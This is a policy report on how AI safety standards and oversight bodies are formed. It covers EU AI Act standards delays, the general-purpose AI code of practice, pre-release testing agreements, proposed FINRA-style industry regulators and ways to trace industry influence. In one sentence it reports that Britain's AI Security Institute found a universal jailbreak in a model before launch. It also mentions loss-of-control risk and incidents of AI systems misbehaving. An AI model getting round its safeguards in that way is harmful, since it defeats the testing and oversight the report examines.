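Several important drafts are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its cybersecurity draft *prEN 18282* (2026), and its *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers the records an AI system keeps of its operation, all went to enquiry in May 2026. Publication is forecast for January 2027 for *prEN 18282* and May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1*.

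Meanwhile, legislators postponed the duties themselves. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and EU governments followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. Companies got much of the 24-month delay that the trade association Bitkom had requested.

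Even the new dates leave little time to spare. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around spring 2027 and might cite the one on record-keeping in late summer, a few months before providers have to comply.

### Why the standards were late

Some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO, where companies are even more dominant. Their best example is the dispute over the quality management standard, which delayed the European work by more than a year. One expert said that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, whose editor worked for Microsoft. The Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it differed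 from the Act on the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

This shows that companies fought for a text that suited them and that the dispute caused delay, but not that they wanted the delay. A company that sells in fifty countries would sincerely prefer one standard to two. The disputed standard was also the first that JTC 21 finished, so the dispute can't explain why the others are even later.

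Limited resources explain part of the delay. Presenting his working group's draft on bias in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport marked the section on measuring bias "help welcomed". He asked listeners to get their national bodies to nominate them, or just to send him papers. This appeal suggests that the committee was short of experts, even on one of its most sensitive subjects.

The subject is also difficult, and the Commission's timetable made the drafting harder. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the Act was published in July 2024, so the drafters worked for more than a year towards requirements that could still change. They then had about nine months until the first deadline. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

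Company preferences may have contributed to some of those problems. Hallensleben said that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements, and a draft full of best practice would fail the Commission's review for lack of detail. But the unrealistic timetable and the difficulty of the work would probably have made the standards late even without resistance from companies.

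The postponement may encourage companies to obstruct the process next time, because those that stalled received the same 16 extra months as those that worked hard on the standards. Legislators could have reduced this problem by bringing some duties, such as keeping records of a system's operation, into force earlier, even without a finished standard.

### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the Act instead provides for a voluntary code of practice on how their developers can meet their duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write it. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

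Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. JTC 21 was slower and did not publish drafts as early in its work.

However, access was unequal because the Commission invited model developers to workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attacked this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access*. The chairs did need to know what developers could carry out, and the Commission promised the other participants minutes of the workshops. But a civil society group can't question a company about an objection it only reads about afterwards.

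The campaigners also complained about the consultancies that the Commission hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, is a Microsoft partner that helps clients introduce Microsoft's AI products. Another, Intellera, was bought in 2024 by Accenture, which sells services based on several developers' models. People who arrange meetings and summarise comments can influence what the chairs notice, although the chairs wrote the text and these ties don't prove that the consultancies changed it. The Commission could have chosen contractors without such ties.

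In early 2025 Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts. Google objected to requirements on copyright and outside testing that it thought went beyond the Act. In the March draft, the chairs softened several measures and made it optional, rather than mandatory, for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final code still requires these developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but largely lets them decide whether any is serious enough to assess fully.

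The chairs kept four risks compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, and harmful manipulation. The final code also kept independent outside testing, although a developer can avoid it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find a qualified tester. The changes therefore weakened protection against discrimination more than against catastrophes. Bengio and some of the other chairs had long studied catastrophic risks, so company pressure may not be the only reason for this difference.

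Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

Companies didn't write the code, but they could refuse to sign it, which gave them a different kind of leverage from the one they have over JTC 21. The chairs knew that a refusal by Google and OpenAI would embarrass the Commission. A harmonised standard doesn't need signatures, but it offers companies more than the code does, because complying with it gives them a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models. If it does, the code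 will be the obvious starting point for drafting them.

### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission may issue common specifications in place of standards if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or that deal poorly with fundamental rights. It may do so only if it also has no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society, and a committee of member states votes on the text.

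Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that doesn't follow the specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

JTC 21 had missed two deadlines by August 2025, yet the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it wasn't planning any common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. This caution is understandable, since the Commission can spare about a dozen officials to review drafts. It would struggle to write a full set of specifications itself and would probably ask the same companies for help. But anyone who benefits from delay has little reason to worry about common specifications if the Commission doesn't turn to them after two missed deadlines.

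The Commission could use the power more narrowly, deciding only the questions of value, such as the largest acceptable gap between men and women in a hiring program, and leaving JTC 21 to standardise the measurements. Officials would need far less technical knowledge for this, and voters could hold elected governments partly responsible for the decisions. Companies would still lobby over the size of the gap, but they would have to lobby people whose names and employers are public.

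The Commission also planned to revise the EU's general standardisation regulation in 2026, after publishing an evaluation of it in June 2025. In May 2025, it proposed giving itself the power to issue common specifications under many older product laws. A revised regulation could require standards bodies to publish the employer and any paying client of every expert who works on a harmonised standard. The Commission could try to include this requirement in its next standardisation request without waiting for a new law, but CEN and CENELEC can refuse such requests.

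## Bodies that depend on companies for model access and money

Developers could pressure the people drafting the EU's code of practice by threatening not to sign it. They have similar leverage over government testers, who usually need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release. Some of the bodies proposed in 2026 would also need developers' money.

### Testing agreements with single developers

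The NIST consortium doesn't test unreleased models for national security risks. Clause 4.6 of its agreement excludes such testing of specific models, so CAISI makes a separate agreement with each developer. This is sensible, since no company would hand an unreleased model to a group that includes its rivals, but it means the consortium's rules don't cover the most sensitive work.

| Arrangement | Developers | Main terms made public |
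|---|---|---|
| US institute, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release, joint research, feedback on safety |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before release, joint research, some testing in classified settings |
| British government memoranda, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Cooperation on security research, mostly without legal obligations |
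| US order of June 2026 | Any that volunteer | Access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners |

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions is valuable because a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain a great deal of information about them. Consortium members all sign the same text, but a developer that negotiates alone can bargain over which version the testers get, how long they keep it and what they may publish.

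Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers still hadn't given it access to their models before release, months after the prime minister had announced that they would. Access has improved since then. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request), and published the result.

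That case is evidence that an institute can embarrass a developer and keep working. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. But if an institute finds a serious flaw three days before a launch and publishes a harsh report, the developer may send its next model late, or send only the version with full safeguards. The institute's staff know this when they write the report. Outsiders can see what an institute publishes but not what it removed, so they can't easily measure how this pressure affects its reports.

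A developer can also agree to testing but limit the time testers get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 got months. The phrase "up to 30 days", used in both the US order and Hassabis's proposal, sets no minimum.

The EU's AI Act takes a firmer approach, letting the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses. This power is mainly useful for models already on the market. A legislature that wanted testing before release would have to require it explicitly, and specify a minimum testing period and the versions that developers must supply.

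### The order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August.

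The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director identifies through classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether its model counts, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else. The order forbids using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order therefore moved part of the early-access work from the agency that publishes testing methods to one that keeps most of its work secret. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer could comply fully without showing anyone whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

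The choice of early-access partners has received too little attention. A bank or software company that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can fix its systems before attackers have the same tool. A developer that helps choose the partners has an obvious incentive to favour good customers. The government could discourage this by publishing the selection criteria and, after the model's release, the list of partners.

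Developers were less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. That same month, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

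This kind of pressure makes refusal riskier, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty because officials can apply it to companies they dislike and not to those they favour. Under a statute, testers would know they would get the model, and the developer would know what it had to hand over and on what grounds the government could delay a release.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a more predictable arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. An industry-funded body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier" and test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Testing would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open models, but models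 below the frontier threshold would be exempt.

Hassabis wants industry money because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The body would also consult developers on the first tests. It would later write tests that developers hadn't seen, so that they couldn't tune their models to pass.

Hassabis's essay doesn't say what share of the board seats outside experts would hold, who would appoint them, or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the funders had to agree, the voluntary stage could last a long time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a precise plan for moving to compulsory rules, along with independent audits, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on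 regulations* (2026).

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the technology companies would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials hadn't decided how to fund it.

The plan then lost its government component. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised the president against a standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to Li's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and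 Anthropic Push Ahead With AI Safety Organisation, Launching as Early as the End of This Year"), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

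The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. Li reports that the authority's organisers were still debating whether it should test models itself, partly because some doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the testing needed.

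### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a voluntary accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. The companies also agreed to try to stop their systems from breaking into other people's. The president compared the document to a constitution, but a company that breaks it faces no stated penalty.

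According to the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the U.S. president. This doesn't show that the donation bought lenient terms, but it is a reason to want written rules, so that the public doesn't have to guess why officials treated a company leniently.

Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so knows FINRA well. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the vice-president and Bessent among the members. The companies negotiated and signed the accord, but the president said the task force would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according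 to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws, so federal supervision could yet return. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told developers to report incidents in which their systems misbehaved, and started work on a 120-day timetable. The 120 days would end around mid-February 2027.

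In the most recent step, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed in early December to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The three developers' own authority doesn't appear to have launched yet.

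The companies will choose their auditors before the control standards are due. An auditor who starts without a standard has to agree with the client on what to check. Gadinis argued in September that AI already had inspectors but lacked a written standard for them to inspect against.

### How FINRA limits its members' influence

FINRA depends on the firms it regulates for money, but they can't easily use this to pressure it. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the American public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resigns has to give up that business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which pay fees based on things like their revenue, staff and trading.

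If three developers split an AI body's $300 million annual cost equally and one left, the body would have to find $100 million or dismiss many of its staff. If 3,000 firms split the same cost equally, one departure would cost the body $100,000. Large brokers pay far more than small ones, so the actual difference is smaller, but a voluntary AI body would still be in a much weaker position than FINRA, even if it copied all of FINRA's rules.

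FINRA's by-laws also require more public governors than industry governors on its board. Firms of different sizes elect some of the industry governors, so the largest firms can't take all the industry seats. The preference for outsiders came partly from a scandal. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted certain shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, and the predecessor agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

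A public majority can weaken over time. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire interests that conflict with the public's. For example, a retired executive with a large holding in a broker might qualify as a public governor under loose rules.

FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which can also change existing rules, inspect FINRA and remove its governors for serious failures. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The three developers' authority would have no such oversight or appeals if it launched as The Information described it.

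Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find paying them cheaper than complying. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG advises law firms in investment disputes, so it has some interest in finding many such firms. Still, the criticism suggests that an AI body should have at least FINRA's safeguards.

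### Credit ratings and auditors that companies hire

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages could approach several agencies and hire whichever looked likely to give the best rating. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models of the housing market were also to blame, but the agencies had little reason to improve them while lenient ratings brought in business.

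Nguyen and colleagues call these agencies the closest analogy to AI companies that fund their own evaluators. The analogy fits the White House accord better than it fits the developers' proposed authority. Under the accord, it seems each company will hire its own auditor and can replace it the next year. If several companies pay into one fund, none can replace the evaluator on its own.

| Body | Who pays | How a payer could leave |
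|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | By giving up most business with the public |
| Credit-rating agency | Usually the borrower it rates | By hiring another agency |
| US accounting standards board | Companies with publicly traded shares, through a legal levy | By leaving the public markets |
| Developers' proposed authority | Probably its founders | By resigning, unless a contract prevents it |
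| Auditor under the accord | The company it audits | By hiring another auditor |

There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a trial published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories. Some kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

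The task force could try something similar by collecting the six companies' fees in one account and assigning the auditors itself. The trial changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. There are also perhaps only a handful of qualified auditing organisations, so random assignment would have few to choose from. Congress asked the SEC in 2010 to consider assigning rating agencies in a similar way, but the SEC never adopted such a system.

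### The accounting model

Gadinis prefers the example of accounting standards. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee in London, which worked much like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the content of its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

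This arrangement would give governments some control without letting a president dictate a safety threshold. That has mattered more since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. An AI body under the SEC would therefore have a supervisor that the president could replace.

Donations can still do harm even when the board is separate from its funders. In early 2001 the foundation behind the new accounting board asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor asked in an internal email whether donating would give Enron any access to the process. A Senate committee released the email after Enron collapsed. Enron apparently never paid. In 2002 Congress created a compulsory levy to fund the American accounting standards board so that it would no longer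 have to ask companies for donations.

A levy of this kind would suit an AI body well. Congress could set a formula based on, say, each developer's spending on computing, and make payment a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. Developers would still fund the body but could no longer withhold the money. The main obstacle is that Congress would have to pass a law.

### Objections from competitors and constitutional lawyers

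Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed rules but objected to these companies writing them. Cohere competes with them, so his complaint is partly commercial, but it could still be right. The two American committees that harmed Hydrolevel and Indian Head also said they were protecting safety.

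Hassabis can partly answer Cohere because the proposal exempts models below the frontier, so a start-up would pay nothing until its model reached the threshold. Li reports that the first round probably wouldn't cover Meta or many open-source developers either. But if hospitals or insurers start asking for a certificate, smaller developers that are exempt will still have to meet a standard that their larger rivals wrote. The larger developers could answer Cohere more convincingly by giving smaller companies, customers and public-interest groups enough seats to block a rule, and by letting someone else set the threshold.

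The word "cartel" best fits a different part of the plan, Hassabis's suggestion that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down are restricting what they produce, which antitrust law usually forbids. A slowdown might still be the right response to a dangerous model, so a public authority should order or approve it, under a law that protects companies that comply. If three companies decided on one privately, outsiders could not easily tell whether they were acting for safety or to protect prices.

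Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, raises a separate, constitutional objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He finds a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because government has less expertise than the developers and moves slowly, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than a US agency. But he warns that supporters of audited self-regulation may underestimate its past failures and the constitutional barriers.

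The main barrier is a doctrine that Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court was more permissive the next year in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, allowing a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency made the final decisions.

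An AI body that only tested models and advised a regulator would probably face little legal risk. The risk would be greater if the body's own decision could keep a model off the market, particularly since a few weeks' delay can cost a developer a great deal. Congress could deal with this by requiring a public agency to confirm each refusal quickly. A purely voluntary body avoids the problem because it has no government power, but for the same reason it can't make a company hand over a model.

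### Keeping industry money away from the specifications

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and fund each differently. AI companies would not fund the writing of specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has knowledge of civil rights.

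For example, in a test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, a publicly funded group would decide which tasks to test and how much help is too much. Companies would pay for the software that runs the test and records the answers, and a separate evaluator would run the test on each model. A developer's engineer could then report software crashes without gaining a say over how much help is allowed.

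The division won't always be this clear, because a tool that can run only multiple-choice questions makes it easy to specify multiple-choice tests and hard to specify anything else. The people writing specifications therefore need some money to commission tools that the companies don't want to build. Neutral money is also hard to find. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation wouldn't qualify, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a government grant can disappear after an election. A levy that Congress fixed for several years would be safer than either.

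They also want to tie funding to access. A developer would promise both for several years in one agreement, which would also cover unreleased systems that it uses internally. It couldn't then keep paying while quietly sending fewer models. This is probably their most useful suggestion for 2027, because it needs only a contract. The contract should name a penalty and set a minimum testing period, since access is of little use if testers receive a model the evening before its launch.

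An evaluator that holds every developer's unreleased models would be an attractive target for espionage, so they also suggest deciding in advance which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. Otherwise officials may classify more and more, which might suit a developer with a bad result. In a later article, CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen accepts that self-regulation can be effective but says public trust will require collaboration with government and others with a stake in the outcome.

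### Staff moves and conflict-of-interest rules

Even a body with its own income has to recruit people who can test advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Former employees of developers know where to look for faults, but they may also own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it.

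US law deals with some of this. Federal officials generally may not work on a matter that would affect a company they hold more than a small stake in or are negotiating with for a job. They should normally stay out of their former employer's cases for a year after joining the government. After leaving, they may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case they handled personally. But an official who tested a developer's model may still take a job with that developer and, in most cases, advise it behind the scenes.

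The White House took a much blunter approach to CAISI. According to Kahn, it replaced its first choice as director, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Burns could instead have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. Delegating those decisions would have been inconvenient, since Anthropic is one of the main developers, but barring everyone who has worked for a main developer would exclude much of the available talent. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Rapid turnover is also a problem, because each new director has to negotiate with companies whose staff know the history better.

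Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to a public body, raise a sharper conflict of interest because the employer usually keeps paying the staff it lends. A long-standing US programme lets universities, state governments and some non-profits lend people to federal agencies, but ordinary companies can't take part. CAISI could therefore use it to borrow a university researcher but not a Google engineer.

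These federal rules wouldn't cover the staff of a private authority or the auditors that companies hire under the accord. The list of possible leaders for the authority shows why these people would need their own rules. One candidate for scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, according to Li. It isn't clear that anyone had approached Christiano, whose expertise in AI safety would be very useful. But a person with all three roles would have to withdraw from any decision about OpenAI's models or about how to divide the work between CAISI and the authority.

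An evaluator who leaves for an AI developer could remember the questions in a hidden test, and the developer could train its next model on them. Auditing has had a similar problem. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the board that inspects American auditors. KPMG then obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and staff improved the paperwork for some of them in advance. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

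A private authority could guard against this by replacing hidden questions whenever someone who has seen them leaves for a developer. It could also make evaluators wait a year before joining a company whose models they tested, and pay them for that year, because an unpaid ban would drive good candidates away. Engineers on loan from developers could build the shared tools, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but they shouldn't see the hidden questions or score any company's model, including a rival's.

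## Checking whether industry has shifted the result

A body can have good rules on money, voting and staff and still move towards what its industry members want. An outsider who suspects this has to find out what the body changed and whether companies caused the change, since a shift that officials wanted for their own reasons isn't capture. Researchers have looked for evidence in public comments, the make-up of committees and companies' internal documents.

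### Tracing requests into the text

The most direct check is to list what each commenter asked for and see who got it:

1. Save the draft that went out for comment and the final text.
2. Split the draft into separate requirements, such as a deadline, a threshold or a duty to report.
3. For each comment, record who sent it, who pays the sender, which requirement it addresses, and whether it asks for something stricter, looser or clearer.
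4. Mark each request as granted or refused, ideally with two people working separately.
5. Compare the success rates of companies and everyone else.

The best-known study of which commenters influence regulation is Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covers more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

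In a later study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, agencies often cite comments they then reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. An outsider should therefore check the text itself rather than rely on the agency's thanks.

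A change that matches a request might have happened without it. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched some 70,000 comments to 12,243 individual requirements that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed. Commenters addressed only 684 of the requirements. The agency revised 69% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Within a single set of rules, the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. Anyone tracing requests should therefore also count how often the body changed requirements that nobody had mentioned.

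Software can do much of the matching, but people still need to read the changes, because an edit as small as replacing "must" with "should" can remove a legal duty. Fan and Yao's program compared the wording of heavily discussed requirements before and after, and classed 58 of them as merely edited. After the two researchers read the texts themselves, that class contained only 15.

### A worked example

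In a hypothetical case, a body publishes a draft guide to testing AI systems and receives 80 requests for changes. Companies make 60 of the requests, and the body accepts 24 of them, or 40%. Everyone else makes the other 20, and the body accepts four, or 20%. The companies' success rate is therefore twice that of everyone else.

With numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance. If the others had won four more requests, the two rates would have been equal. The ratio also depends on how the researcher counts requests. If a trade association and ten of its members all ask for the same change, the researcher should count one request, because counting each separately would record a single success eleven times.

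The gap could also come from what each side asked for. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the comment was about substance. The table applies a similar pattern to the invented figures.

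| Kind of request | Companies got | Others got |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 22 of 44 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| A change of policy | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| All requests | 24 of 60 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

In this case the body treated both sides identically. Companies did better overall only because most of their requests were easy to grant. Companies could also do better because their comments were more useful, for example if most companies sent test data and replacement text while most other groups sent general objections. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

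This would show that officials had not favoured companies, but companies might still have had more influence because they can afford to produce the data. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, covers 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

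Requests that nobody made can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose the companies had considered another 60 requests but dropped them as hopeless. If they had made and lost them all, their success rate would have been 24 of 120, or 20%, the same as everyone else's. Suppose instead that they had persuaded officials to include 20 other provisions they wanted in the first draft. Counting these as successes would give them 44 of 80, or 55%, and raise the ratio to 2.75.

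A draft can suit companies before comments open. When Britain consulted on AI and copyright, only 3% of respondents backed the government's preferred option, which would have let developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. These supporters were concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies, according to *Dream machine* (2026). A count of requested changes would miss them because they wanted the option kept as it was. Their support doesn't prove that they persuaded the government to propose it.

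Companies can also win changes after the comment period. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House reviewed before agencies issued them. A rule was more likely to change during the review if only business groups lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) cites their later work covering 2005 to 2011, in which the text of rules that attracted lobbying changed by 18% on average during the final review.

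Legislators may be part of the explanation too. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns directed at US agencies, found that coalitions succeeded more often when more members of Congress supported them, and that legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. An official who grants a company's request may therefore be responding to legislators who support it.

### Tracing in AI consultations

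Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments on US federal AI proposals had any influence, because many of the proposals hadn't yet led to regulation. Some voluntary guidance is further along, so a researcher could start with NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lost about half of its suggested actions after public comment.

The coding now takes much less work than when Yackee and Yackee did their study. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, used a language model to sort 4,322 responses to an EU consultation on digital consumer protection. It produced 15,368 topic labels, supported by 20,951 quotations from the responses, so readers can check any label against its source. The system would need only new instructions and new data to handle an AI consultation.

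Identifying the source of a comment can be harder than sorting its content. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did in comments of the same length. They suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, so a study that counts only companies' own comments would miss part of their case. Individuals can also have commercial ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article on AI policy had business affiliations that it didn't disclose.

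Some bodies don't disclose who sent each comment, sometimes for good reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 responses to its draft without naming the senders, because the feedback form had promised privacy. It does disclose that academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions, but readers can't tell which sector asked for a particular change. A body could make this traceable without identifying individuals by publishing the sender's sector beside each request.

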